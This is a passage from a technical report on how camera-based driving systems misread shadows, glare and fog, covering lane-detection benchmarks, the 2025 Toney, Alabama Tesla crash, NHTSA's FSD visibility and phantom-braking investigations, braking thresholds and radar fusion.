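SCNN came with the dataset, and its score is now mainly of historical interest. The gap between normal and shadow images has since shrunk by more than half. It is still large, with DLNet scoring about 94 on normal images and about 84 on shadow images, but shadow is no longer among the hardest categories. DLNet scores 80.13 on crowded roads, about 76 at night and in dazzling light, and only 56.77 where no lines are visible.

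The shadow images and the normal ones show different roads, so the 10-point gap may partly reflect other differences, such as narrower lanes or more worn paint. The F1 score also falls both when a detector misses a line in the shade and when it reports a shadow edge as a line, and this section is about only the second error. CULane counts false lines separately only in its category for junctions with no lane lines, where DLNet reported 1,098 of them.

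The total score can also hide a decline in performance on shadow images. According to *Real-Time Lane Detection via Efficient Feature Alignment and Covariance Optimization* (2026), these make up 2.7% of the test set, or about 940 images. A one-point drop in that category therefore lowers the total by about 0.03 points. In the same paper, training ENet, a small network, with an additional objective raised its total score from 69.9 to 71.66 but lowered its shadow score from 68.65 to 67.71.

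A fall of 0.94 could be partly chance, because there are so few shadow images and many of them probably come from the same drives. Differences between separate methods can be larger. In the *GFSR* comparison, GANet has a slightly higher total than CondLaneNet, 79.63 against 79.48, but its shadow score is 2.59 points lower. An engineer who replaced CondLaneNet with GANet because of the higher total would ship a worse lane detector for shaded roads.

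These benchmarks use shadows that happened to be on the road. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) is about shadows that someone could arrange on purpose.

### Remedies and what they achieve

One idea is to remove the effect of lighting before the image reaches the network. The logarithm turns the product of reflectance and illumination into a sum. For the red and green channels of a pixel, this gives

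*log(I_red / I_green) = log(R_red / R_green) + log(L_red / L_green)*

Moving from sun to shade changes only the last term, and by the same amount for every surface. The same is true for the ratio of blue to green. On a plot of the two ratios, a shadow therefore shifts the pixels of every surface in the same direction. A pixel's position at right angles to that direction is the same in sun and shade, and an image made from these positions is called an illumination-invariant image.

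The method assumes that light in every shadow has the same colour, which is untrue under leaves or bridges. A worse drawback for lane detection is that an invariant image may erase the lane line together with the shadow, because asphalt, tar and white paint are all roughly grey and differ in brightness but hardly at all in their colour ratios. The method seems better suited to finding the road surface as a whole, and a lane detector would also need the original image.

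A second approach, shadow augmentation, adds artificial shadows to training images and leaves the labels unchanged. The network then trains on many dark shapes that are not obstacles and many dark edges that are not lanes. The artificial shadows have to be realistic. If the software darkens all colours equally and gives every shadow a sharp edge, they look more like tar, and the network can't learn the colour and softness that distinguish real shade.

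The evidence that specialised training images help with cast shadows is thin. *Keep your Eyes on the Lane* (2020) compared LaneATT, a general-purpose detector, with SIM-CycleGAN, a method designed for night and shadow scenes. LaneATT did better in both categories. A better general design helped more than the specialised images, but the two detectors also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not show that the images were useless. A more recent project, *HG-Lane* (2026), generated versions of 5,000 normal CULane images in snow, rain, fog, night and dusk, but did not include cast shadows as a category.

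Some of the largest gains in shadow have come from changes that were not aimed at shadows. CLRNet and its successor CLRerNet offer a fairly clean comparison, because *DiffusionLane* lists both with the same image-processing network. CLRerNet uses the overlap between predicted and true lines both to match predictions to lanes in training and to calculate the error, which makes its confidence scores more reliable. It scored 83.16 in shadow, compared with 79.92 for CLRNet, but only 93.93 compared with 93.49 in normal images. In dazzling light it scored lower than CLRNet, at 73.88 compared with 74.57.

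A gain of 3.24 points fits the idea that unreliable confidence scores are a particular problem in shade, where a detector has several plausible lines to choose from. It doesn't prove it, because near-duplicate images were also removed from CLRerNet's training set, which may account for part of the improvement.

The remaining option is to use several successive images. *SIGMA-Lane* (2026) carries information about each lane from one image to the next and avoids updating it where a vehicle blocks the view. On VIL-100, a set of road videos, it had an F1 score of 0.940 out of 1 and the lowest rates of flickering and missing lanes among the methods compared. On a second set, OpenLane-V, it had the highest F1 score, 0.838. However, the lanes detected by LaneTCA, which combines several recent images, overlapped the true lanes better on average.

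Those tests concerned lanes hidden behind vehicles, and the benefit may not carry over to shadows. A passing truck hides a lane only briefly, so the system can fill the gap using earlier images. A guard rail's shadow appears in every image and moves between images just as a painted line does. Using earlier images will suppress a false lane that flickers, but it could make a steady one more persistent. The approach is more promising for obstacles, because several images let the system use parallax.

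### The Alabama crash of February 2025

Shadows became a popular explanation for a crash in Toney, Alabama, in which a Tesla Model 3 left a straight road in daylight and hit a tree. Carscoops (2025) dates the crash to 26 February. The driver, named in reports as Wally, said the car was running FSD version 13.2.8. Carscoops gives that version's release date as 11 May, which can't be right if the car was using it in February.

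Video of the crash from the car's cameras shows it driving normally for 31 seconds along a two-lane road in bright sun, with long shadows on the ground. Just as an oncoming vehicle passes, the car turns hard left, crosses the other lane, leaves the road, hits a tree and rolls over. The impact comes less than three seconds after the turn begins. The driver said he had been travelling at about 55 mph (89 km/h). He needed seven stitches in his chin.

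In Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving veers off road, flips car in scary crash*, the driver said that the wheel started turning rapidly and he had no time to react. The article suggested, as speculation, that FSD might have mistaken the shadows for something it was about to hit. Many viewers were less cautious about this explanation.

The video gives the idea some support, because there were shadows on the road and no visible obstacle. But Futurism notes that the car drove over several tree shadows before the swerve without any obvious reaction. One shadow might have had an unusual shape or a sharper edge than the rest, but the passing vehicle is an equally plausible cause, since the swerve began at almost the same moment. The video doesn't show how the software interpreted the scene.

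It also doesn't show who turned the wheel. The driver asked Tesla for the car's data. In a Straight Dope message board thread called *Self driving cars are still decades away*, posters debated a data report that a driver had published after a crash. They don't name the crash, but the straight road, the tree and the published data match the Toney crash. The report included graphs of speed, steering angle, brake use and steering torque, the twisting force on the steering shaft.

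The steering torque should in principle show whether the driver or the car began the turn. If a driver turns the wheel left, the shaft twists to the left. If the motor turns it left and nobody is holding on, the heavy steering wheel lags, and the sensor briefly registers a twist to the right. One poster saw a leftward twist for almost the whole period before the impact, which would mean that the driver, perhaps by accident, had steered off the road and overridden FSD. Another saw the brief rightward twist that a motor would produce.

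Anonymous readers of a graph can't resolve this, and they also disagreed about whether the driver had braked before the impact. One of them pointed out that about 1.5 seconds passed between the first steering movement and the impact, so if the report contained only one reading a second, the smooth curves would rest on one or two real measurements. The order of events would then be lost. The order matters because a driver can twist the shaft either by starting a swerve or by grabbing the wheel in response to one.

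The shadow explanation requires that FSD started the turn and that a shadow caused it to do so, and neither has been proven. Torque readings at a much higher rate could settle the first. To test the second, Tesla could run the same software on the original recording with the shadows edited out and check whether the planned path still turned left. A log of detected objects might help, but with an end-to-end network, an empty log would not rule out the shadow as the cause.

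Tesla's public crash reports are unlikely to provide the missing information. Electrek found that Tesla, in its filing on a later, fatal crash in Alabama, confirmed that its automation was engaged but redacted the narrative and the software version as confidential business information.

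## Glare, darkness and fog, and the failure to notice them

When a camera-based system mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the image often contains enough information to tell the two apart. Glare, darkness, fog and dirt can remove that information. If the software recognises that the image is too poor, it can still avoid a crash by slowing the car or warning the driver. The more dangerous fault is failing to notice the problem and driving on as if the road were clear.

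### How much brightness a camera can record

A camera's *dynamic range* is the ratio between the brightest and the darkest light it can record in one image. Engineers express it in decibels (dB):

*dynamic range = 20 log₁₀(brightest / darkest)*

A ratio of a thousand to one is 60 dB, and a million to one is 120 dB.

Light releases electrons in each cell of the sensor, and a cell can hold only a limited number. Once it is full, or *saturated*, more light does not change its reading. In dim light, electronic noise hides any signal of just a few electrons. A cell that holds 10,000 electrons and has a noise level of 2.5 electrons covers a brightness ratio of 4,000, or 72 dB. Merging exposures whose lengths differ by up to a factor of 256 adds 48 dB, for a total of 120 dB.

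Some road scenes exceed even that. The midday sun is roughly half a million times as bright as the sunlit asphalt below it, a difference of 114 dB. If shaded asphalt gets a tenth of the light, the difference grows to 134 dB. A car does not need to record detail on the sun itself, so a few saturated pixels there do no harm. Saturation becomes a problem when it spreads to the sky around a traffic light or to a wet road that reflects the sun.

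Tunnel exits are a common example. Daylight outside may be a thousand times stronger than the lighting inside, but from deep in the tunnel the exit fills only a small part of the image. A camera that sets its exposure by average brightness will therefore expose for the walls and turn the exit white, along with any vehicle stopped just beyond it. If the exposure takes half a second to adjust as the car emerges, the car travels 14 metres at 100 km/h with washed-out images. Merging several exposures reduces the problem.

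### How flare, darkness, fog and dirt degrade an image

Bright light can also spoil parts of the image that it does not saturate. Some of it reflects off the surfaces inside the lens and lands elsewhere on the sensor, an effect known as flare. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, describe flare as a line of coloured spots that can cover details. Scattered light can also form a pale veil over much of the image. If two neighbouring surfaces send *A* and *B* units of light to the camera, and stray light adds *S* to both, the contrast between them is

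*C = (A − B) / (A + B + 2S)*

If the road sends 12 units of light to the camera and a pedestrian's dark coat sends 4, the contrast is 0.5. Adding 40 units of stray light to both cuts it to 0.08. If software could estimate the stray light, it could subtract it and restore the contrast, but it can't subtract the random noise that comes with that light.

The noise exists because light arrives as individual photons at random times. If a cell collects *N* photons on average, the count varies by about √*N*, so the signal is about √*N* times as large as the noise. That ratio is 100 with 10,000 photons but only 10 with 100 photons, which is why images taken at night look grainy.

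A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves across the image. If a car is turning at 20 degrees a second and its camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 30-millisecond exposure smears the image by about 10 pixels. A 15-centimetre lane line 20 metres away is only 7.5 pixels wide. A 5-millisecond exposure reduces the smear to less than 2 pixels but collects only a sixth of the light, which makes the signal-to-noise ratio about 2.4 times worse.

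Fog scatters light from an object away from the camera and scatters other light into its path. The contrast between an object and its background falls exponentially with distance *d*:

*C = C₀ e^(−3d / V)*

Here *C₀* is the contrast in clear air and *V* is the visibility, taken as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. The table shows how much contrast remains at shorter distances.

| Distance to the object | Visibility 500 m | Visibility 150 m | Visibility 50 m |
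|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 86% | 61% | 22% |
| 50 m | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 100 m | 55% | 14% | 0.2% |

A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 97 metres to stop from 100 km/h. When fog reduces visibility to 150 metres, an object 97 metres away has lost about 86% of its contrast. The nearest lane lines may still look sharp, so the image as a whole can seem clearer than it is. Airborne dust and smoke have much the same effect.

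Dirt on the lens blocks or blurs the same part of every image, and water drops bend light like small lenses. The wipers can clear the windscreen in front of a forward camera, but cameras on the outside of the car need another way to stay clean.

### What poor images do to detectors

Ceccarelli and Secci examined how each part of a camera could fail. Their list includes blur, wrong brightness, flare, condensation, ice, rain, dirt, a cracked lens, dead pixels and faults in the image signal processor. They separated failures that leave the car with no image from those that alter the image. An altered image is harder to notice than a missing one because the software still receives something that looks like a road.

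To measure the effects, Ceccarelli and Secci added these failures to images from KITTI, a public set of 7,481 labelled street images from Karlsruhe. They created 130 versions of the failures, including 25 levels of blur, 36 patterns of dirt and 10 levels of brightness, from completely black to almost white. They then ran six object detectors on the altered images, four using a single camera and two using a stereo pair. A car detection counted as correct only if its box overlapped the true box by at least 70%.

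Some failures greatly reduced detection and others had almost no effect. In a separate experiment, the researchers added the failures to the camera images of a simulated self-driving car, and some made it drive wrongly. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the detectors are old. The researchers also lacked the data to estimate how often each failure occurs, so their results cannot be used to calculate crash risk.

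The method also leaves out some effects of real conditions, as do newer tests that alter clean images. Darkening a daytime image does not reproduce the photon noise of a real night image, so a detector could cope with the darkened image and still fail at night. Overlaying raindrops on a street scene leaves out how real drops bend light from the scene behind them.

The alternative is to collect real images in each condition, as was done for the lane benchmark CULane. On that benchmark, the lane detector DLNet's scores at night and in dazzling light are each about 81% of its normal score. Real images avoid the problem of artificial noise, but as with the shadow images, differences between the roads may explain part of the drop. CULane has no fog category.

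Ceccarelli and Secci suggest that training a detector on images with randomly altered brightness and contrast may protect it against similar camera failures. Of the four single-camera detectors they tested, one was trained this way, and the other three were trained only on cropped and mirrored images. If they are right, an update that changes the training images could make a car perform better or worse in glare even if its cameras stay the same.

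### How software can judge whether the cameras see enough

Degradation detection software checks whether the camera images are still good enough to drive by. The simplest method measures the image itself, for example by counting saturated pixels or checking how sharp the edges are. Dirt is fairly easy to find this way because it stays in one place in the image while the scene moves. Engineers can also train a separate network on images labelled for fog, dust or glare.

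Measurements of the whole image can miss a loss of visibility in a small but important area. A car 60 metres ahead that is 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high covers about 750 pixels in the example camera. If the image has 1.2 million pixels, glare could hide that car by saturating 0.06% of them. These measurements can also cause false alarms, because an empty road through snow has few sharp edges even in clear air.

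Another approach is to use the driving network's own uncertainty. Many networks turn raw scores for the possible classes into probabilities. With two classes whose raw scores are *z₁* and *z₂*, the probability of the first is

*p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(z₂ − z₁))*

If a network's raw scores for two classes are 6 and 2, it gives the first class a probability of 98%. If fog lowers both scores by 3, the probability is still 98%, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. Degradation detection that relies on the network's confidence can therefore miss the fog, because the confidence stays the same even when the evidence is much weaker.

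Missed objects are an even harder problem. If fog hides a truck completely, the network produces no detection that could be marked as uncertain, and it may classify the road as empty with high confidence. MonoDepth, the research network described earlier, made a similar error when it predicted flat road where a refrigerator stood. Engineers can run several networks and treat disagreement as a warning sign, but networks trained on the same images may all make the same mistake.

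A third approach is to look for things that should be visible. If a map lists road signs every 20 metres and the car detects none beyond 80 metres, the visibility is probably about 80 metres. A car that has to stop within that distance, with the same reaction time and braking as before, should not exceed about 88 km/h. The software can also raise an alarm when a vehicle it was tracking vanishes without leaving the road, but this doesn't help with a vehicle it never detected.

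All these methods need a threshold, which is hard to choose because poor visibility is rare. Suppose visibility is too poor for safe driving in 1 minute out of every 1,000, and a degradation detector catches 95% of those minutes but also raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In 100,000 minutes of driving, it would give 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about 91% of its alarms would be false. Drivers would learn to ignore them. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would miss more real fog.

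The threshold also has to suit the car's driving software version. A new network may handle light fog but fail in low sun, while the previous one did the opposite. If engineers keep the old degradation detector, it could give unnecessary warnings in light fog and fail to warn about low sun.

### The US investigation of Tesla's FSD

The largest public case about this fault is the investigation of Tesla's FSD by the US regulator, NHTSA. It opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 after four crash reports. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, an article on CarComplaints.com, reports that a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian in one of the crashes. The other three involved Model 3 cars.

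At first NHTSA asked broadly whether FSD could detect and respond to poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which focuses on whether the system detects degraded vision and alerts the driver in time. With the 2025 and 2026 models added, NHTSA's estimate of the cars covered has risen from about 2.4 million to 3,203,754.

NHTSA counts nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. Two of the reports came from Tesla, and the other seven came from mandatory US crash reports or the press. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system had not detected common conditions that impaired the cameras, or had not alerted the driver until immediately before the crash. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers the 97-metre stopping distance calculated above in 3.5 seconds, so a driver alerted one second before impact has little chance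 of avoiding it.

Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, again with missing or late warnings. In each crash, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

There may be more crashes that neither NHTSA nor Tesla has identified. Tesla told the regulator that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing all crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. Tesla also did not report the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 until 27 June 2024, seven months later. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) announced a separate audit because Tesla had filed numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes.

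According to a letter from the Office of Senator Markey, a critic of Tesla, the company's automatic reporting could also miss some of the worst crashes, because it receives nothing if a crash destroys the equipment that sends data from the car.

The true number of such crashes is therefore probably higher than nine. The count is also little help in comparing FSD with human drivers, who crash in fog and glare too. That comparison would require the distance driven in poor visibility with FSD on and with it off. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not for mileage in fog or glare.

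### What Tesla changed and what it claims

Tesla introduced its degradation detection in 2021, when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It started work on a revised version on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. When NHTSA upgraded the case almost 21 months later, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the revision or which cars had it.

According to Tesla's own analysis, the revised version might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. "Affected" could mean only that the driver would have been warned earlier, and Tesla identified no such benefit in the other six crashes. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and revised versions.

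Tesla made a much stronger claim about its camera images on an earnings call in April 2025. According to NHTSA, the company said it had developed a breakthrough "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the degradation cameras experience in glare. In a loose sense, every digital camera counts photons, because each cell of its sensor produces a charge proportional to the number of photons that hit it, as Ceccarelli and Secci explain.

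Tesla may mean that its network receives the sensor's raw values instead of an image that a signal processor has already adjusted. Raw values could help because the adjustment can remove faint contrast. If a processor compresses a brightness range of a million to one into 256 evenly spaced steps on a logarithmic scale, each step is a change of about 5.6%. A truck in fog that differs in brightness from its background by 3% may then get the same value as the background, while their raw values could still differ.

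Raw pixel values can't restore detail in saturated pixels, remove the noise that stray light adds, or recover light that fog has scattered away. Tesla's claim to eliminate degradation in glare is therefore doubtful as a general statement, although using raw values might still prevent some crashes. Measuring the effect would require a comparison on the same roads, in the same light, with and without the change.

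### What NHTSA asked for in 2026

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked for a technical description of photon counting, a list of the cars and software versions that use it, and Tesla's assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash. It also asked about two pieces of degradation-detection software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, Tesla must state how much training data shows fog, glare and dust, how many alarms were correct and how many false, how many cases were missed, and what the thresholds are. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla adjusted those thresholds because of photon counting.

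NHTSA also wants details of every change Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless slowdowns in poor visibility, including any resulting rise in missed objects. It asks Tesla to explain how it defines "regressions", a term that appears frequently in the company's internal documents on system performance, and to provide comparisons between software versions. The answers could show whether an update that made FSD smoother also made it worse at detecting fog.

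A warning also has to get the driver's attention. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affects safety. Using alarming alerts less often might make drivers take the remaining ones more seriously, but a driver looking at the road can easily miss a silent yellow message.

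Drivers are also less likely to watch for poor visibility if they believe the system can handle it. NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Musk replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

The regulator also requested the material behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting hazards that cameras miss. The article acknowledges that the contents are unknown, and the document's title alone is weak evidence for this claim.

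Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on photon counting, regressions, the crashes and needless braking. Answers about the alert's colour and the performance of the two failsafes were still due on 12 August.

Much of what Tesla sent NHTSA may never become public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire earlier response, so no public version exists. Tesla made similar requests for data on 22 reported incidents in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) and on 8 in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026). Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that nearly all of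 the 55 documents on the investigation page either were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

The investigation appears to have remained open in late 2026, with no reported recall. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reports that Tesla began sending version 15 to early-access users in November. Tesla says the release has an upgraded vision encoder and claims it handles speed better in bad weather, but gives no figure for the improvement. The new encoder could fail in different conditions, so test results for the degradation detector in older versions may not apply to version 15.

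## How a false detection turns into unexpected braking

If engineers let a car brake on weaker evidence, it is less likely to hit an object that is hard to see, but it also brakes more often for objects that do not exist. The right balance depends on how often false detections occur and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### From a detector score to the brakes

For example, a car might be travelling at 110 km/h towards the shadow of an overhead sign 80 metres ahead. The detector marks the shadow as a possible vehicle with a score of 0.55, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the detection passes to the tracker. A typical tracker starts a provisional record and confirms it only after further detections, for example three in five images. Because the shadow doesn't move, the tracker records it as a stopped vehicle that the car is approaching at 110 km/h.

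The planner then checks whether the object is in the car's path and how hard the car would have to brake. Stopping from speed *v* within distance *d* takes a deceleration of

*a = v² / 2d*

which is 5.8 m/s² here, much harder than drivers normally brake. The planner might start at 4 m/s² and increase the braking later if necessary. As the car gets closer, the camera resolves the grain of the asphalt and the lane lines that run through the shadow. The score falls below the threshold, the tracker drops the object after a few misses, and the planner releases the brakes. If this takes 1.5 seconds, the car has lost 6 m/s, or about 13 mph (22 km/h), and the driver has seen nothing but an empty road.

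A network trained end to end may skip these steps and plan a slower path because slowing down was usually right in similar-looking training scenes.

### How sure the car has to be

Let *p* be the probability that the object is real. If the car doesn't brake, the expected cost is *p* times the cost of a miss. If it does brake, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false stop. The car should therefore brake when

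*p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_stop*

If a miss is *R* times as costly as a false stop, this becomes

*p > 1 / (1 + R)*

If hitting a real object is 100 times as bad as braking for a false one, the car should brake once the probability that the object is real exceeds about 1%. At that threshold, about 99 out of 100 stops would be false, and braking would still be the better choice. The formula assumes that braking always prevents the crash and does no harm when the object is real.

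The ratio also changes with the situation. A truck close behind makes a false stop more dangerous, and if this lowers the ratio to 10 to 1, the threshold rises to about 9%. A slight slowdown does less harm than a hard stop, so weaker evidence can justify it. A planner that follows this logic will turn many false detections into partial slowdowns and few into full stops.

With a threshold this low, a small change in the network can have a large effect. Suppose an update raises the network's estimated probability that a certain kind of tree shadow is an obstacle from 0.5% to 2%. The car will start braking for shadows it used to ignore, although nobody has changed the planner or the threshold. A test that only counts confident detections would miss the change, because 2% is still a low probability.

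### Why rare errors add up

A camera that takes 36 images a second produces 129,600 an hour. If one image in a million starts a false alarm, the car has one about every 7.7 hours of driving. A fleet of 695,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day would have about 90,000 false alarms a day.

Obstacles that require hard braking are even rarer. Suppose a car meets one every 1,000 hours. It has about 130 false alarms in that time, so even if it detects every real obstacle, fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. If missing a real obstacle is 100 times as bad as braking for a false one, that is just below the threshold for braking, and the car should wait for more evidence.

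A shadow looks almost the same from one image to the next, so a false detection it causes can carry over. If the error has a 95% chance of carrying over each time, a rule that requires five images in a row still lets through 0.95⁴, or 81%, of the false alarms, and they would occur every 9.5 hours instead of every 7.7. If errors in successive images were independent, waiting for a second image would work extremely well. Two one-in-a-million errors would coincide about once in 880 years of continuous driving, and the car would travel less than a metre while it waited.

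Waiting a full second would stop about 83% of them, but it would also delay braking for real obstacles, as Uber's one-second delay did in Tempe. Extra images help more when they contain new information, such as parallax or texture that the camera can resolve only at close range.

### The US investigation of unexpected braking in Teslas

NHTSA opened investigation PE22002 on 16 February 2022, after owners of 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars complained of sudden slowdowns. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the closing record, gives the number of cars as 695,000. The investigation covered Autopilot, FSD and Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which keeps a set speed and a gap to the car ahead.

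Drivers typically reported that their car was traveling at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in the lane, when it slowed by 10–20 mph (16–32 km/h) within one to three seconds. Many said the braking happened in sunny conditions with shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override it, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

NHTSA concluded that the problem was not a glitch in collision warning and AEB, contrary to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tesla ‘phantom braking’ issue is focus of federal safety probe*. AEB in these cars works whether or not the driver-assistance system is on, and it comes with audible and visual warnings, but the slowdowns in the complaints occurred only while that system was engaged.

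In its closing record, NHTSA listed no crashes, injuries or deaths, although The Inquirer had mentioned at least one complaint that reported an injury. The size of the slowdowns may help explain the absence of crashes. If a following driver brakes equally hard but reacts 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by 1.5 seconds. Losing 15 mph shrinks it by about 10 metres. A full stop from 70 mph (113 km/h) shrinks it by 47 metres, more than the 31 metres between two cars travelling one second apart at that speed.

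#### What the number of complaints means

The total of about 25,900 reports excludes duplicates. Tesla supplied 25,731 of them, and NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists 1,182 complaints that owners sent to the regulator. These add up to about 1,000 more than the total, so most owners who complained to NHTSA had probably complained to Tesla too. The closing record also lists a total of 3,547 distinct vehicles, without specifying which reports that figure covers. If it covers all of them, there were about seven reports per vehicle on average.

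Publicity strongly affected when people complained. According to the Inquirer, NHTSA received 34 complaints in 22 months, then 107 in three months. In the two weeks after a Washington Post article in early February 2022, it received about 250. NHTSA noted that complaints coincided with press coverage, the opening of the investigation and Tesla's October 2021 recall. The article may have prompted people to report slowdowns that had happened months earlier, so the February jump does not show that the cars suddenly got worse.

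The earlier rise is harder to attribute to publicity alone. NHTSA dates the trend to November 2021, around the time many owners received software update 2021.40. Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, wrote in *Tesla has a serious phantom braking problem in Autopilot* that unexpected braking had been rare on his Model 3 before the update. Afterward he counted several events per drive, up to one every 10 km. In one case his car braked hard while passing a merging car, apparently reacting as if that car were about to move into his lane.

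This is one driver's count, but it compares the same car before and after the update, so a difference between cars can't explain the change. The season could explain part of it, because a car updated in autumn encounters longer shadows than it did with the old software in summer. At a latitude of 40 degrees, an 8-metre pole casts a midday shadow about 2.4 metres long in late June and 13 metres long in mid-November. Lambert also found that some owners with the latest software had the problem and others did not. Differences in roads, weather or hardware could explain this.

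Vice's *More Phantom Braking in Teslas* noted that Elon Musk had said the problem would be fixed in October 2020. When the article was published, it was unclear whether Tesla had fixed the problem and then reintroduced it.

#### The updates of 2022 and the end of the investigation

Tesla released two updates aimed at the problem, 2022.4.5.1 in February 2022 and 2022.4.5.17 in March. NHTSA counted 45 reported incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in 2026 before it closed the case.

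The updates may explain the fall in complaints, but news coverage had also faded, and some owners may have stopped reporting slowdowns or stopped using the function. One Model Y owner from Pennsylvania told the Inquirer that he had given up cruise control after about eight slowdowns, from around 70 mph to 40 mph. A driver like him would have no further incidents to report even if the software had not changed. A better measure would be how often per 1,000 km drivers press the accelerator during an automatic slowdown, before and after each update, but the closing record does not include this rate.

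NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026, more than four years after opening it, without requiring any action from Tesla. It said the demonstrated hazard was low, noting that the cars had stayed in their lanes and that the gap to following vehicles had not shrunk enough to cause a collision. It also said that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect and that it could act again later.

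### Would radar have helped?

NHTSA found that some behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data coincided with the company's move to cameras alone in mid-2021. This is the most direct official evidence that removing radar mattered, but it is only a match in timing. The record doesn't compare cars with and without radar running the same software.

Tesla has argued that radar added noise, and that when sensors disagree, the car's software still has to select which one to rely on. Radar does produce false alarms of its own. Many car radars measure distance and closing speed well but height poorly, so a bridge or an overhead sign can register as a stopped vehicle in the lane. Software can avoid this by ignoring most stationary echoes, but then radar is little help in confirming that a stopped vehicle is really there.

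A simple example shows the choice. Suppose a camera system reports a false object at 2% of shadows and misses 1% of real objects, while a radar reports a false object at 1% of the same places and misses 5% of real objects. If their errors are unrelated, the results are:

| What makes the car brake | False alarms | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 2% | 1% |
| Radar alone | 1% | 5% |
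| Either sensor | 3% | 0.05% |
| Both sensors together | 0.02% | 6% |

Requiring a detection from both sensors nearly eliminates false alarms but makes misses six times as common as with the camera alone. Accepting a detection from either sensor does the reverse. Software that accounts for how reliable each sensor is in a given situation can do better than both rules. In principle, an extra sensor cannot make such software worse, because it can ignore useless readings. Tesla's case is therefore mainly practical, since engineers may get the weighting wrong and have to test it again whenever either part changes.

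Radar should help most with the shadow of a tree or a pole on an open road, because the shadow returns no echo. It may help much less under a bridge, where the camera records a dark band and the radar receives an echo from the bridge itself. The two errors then occur in the same place, so requiring both sensors to agree would not prevent the braking.

Reports about vehicles other than Teslas show that unexpected braking is not unique to camera-only cars. Caradisiac's *Freinages fantômes*, a French article about emergency braking systems that combine cameras and radar, attributes the braking to sharp shadows under bridges and metal signs that reflect radar badly. It gives no test results, and some of its claims are wrong. For example, it says such a car can go from 130 km/h to almost a standstill in a few tenths of a second, which would take about four seconds even with very hard braking.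 *Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’* (Topalidou, 2026) reports that eleven drivers have filed a legal complaint and that the transport ministry is investigating possible software or sensor faults.

Truck drivers have described similar problems. Some told regulators that guardrails on curves and shadows from overpasses had set off their emergency brakes, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*. NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle on the road. Some of those trucks stopped completely in their lane. The article doesn't identify the trucks' sensors, and a driver who sees the shadow of a bridge can't tell whether the system reacted to the shadow or to the bridge.

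The case against relying on cameras alone rests partly on complaint counts. The Inquirer reported far more complaints about Teslas than about other makes, which largely used radar. Those counts are not adjusted for how many cars each maker had sold or how often their drivers used the function. Perception experts also told the newspaper that cameras are more easily confused than radar about distance or an upcoming billboard.

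The Tesla complaints also involved circumstances other than shadows. In a Washington Post analysis, about a third of the slowdowns occurred on two-lane roads or highways in circumstances such as a truck approaching from the opposite direction. Radar measures the truck's speed directly, but the software still has to work out which lane the truck is in. At 200 metres, a truck in the next lane is only about one degree to the side, so a small error in the estimated curve of the road could make the software place the truck in the car's path.

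#### Hard braking in Waymo and Zoox test cars

Test drivers for Waymo and Zoox, whose cars carry cameras, lidar and radar, have also reported unexplained hard braking. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* summarises TechCrunch's investigation of workplace injury data it obtained from a US safety agency. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, largely from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix was off work for over 150 days after the car braked hard for no known reason. The braking was also unexplained in at least two more cases.

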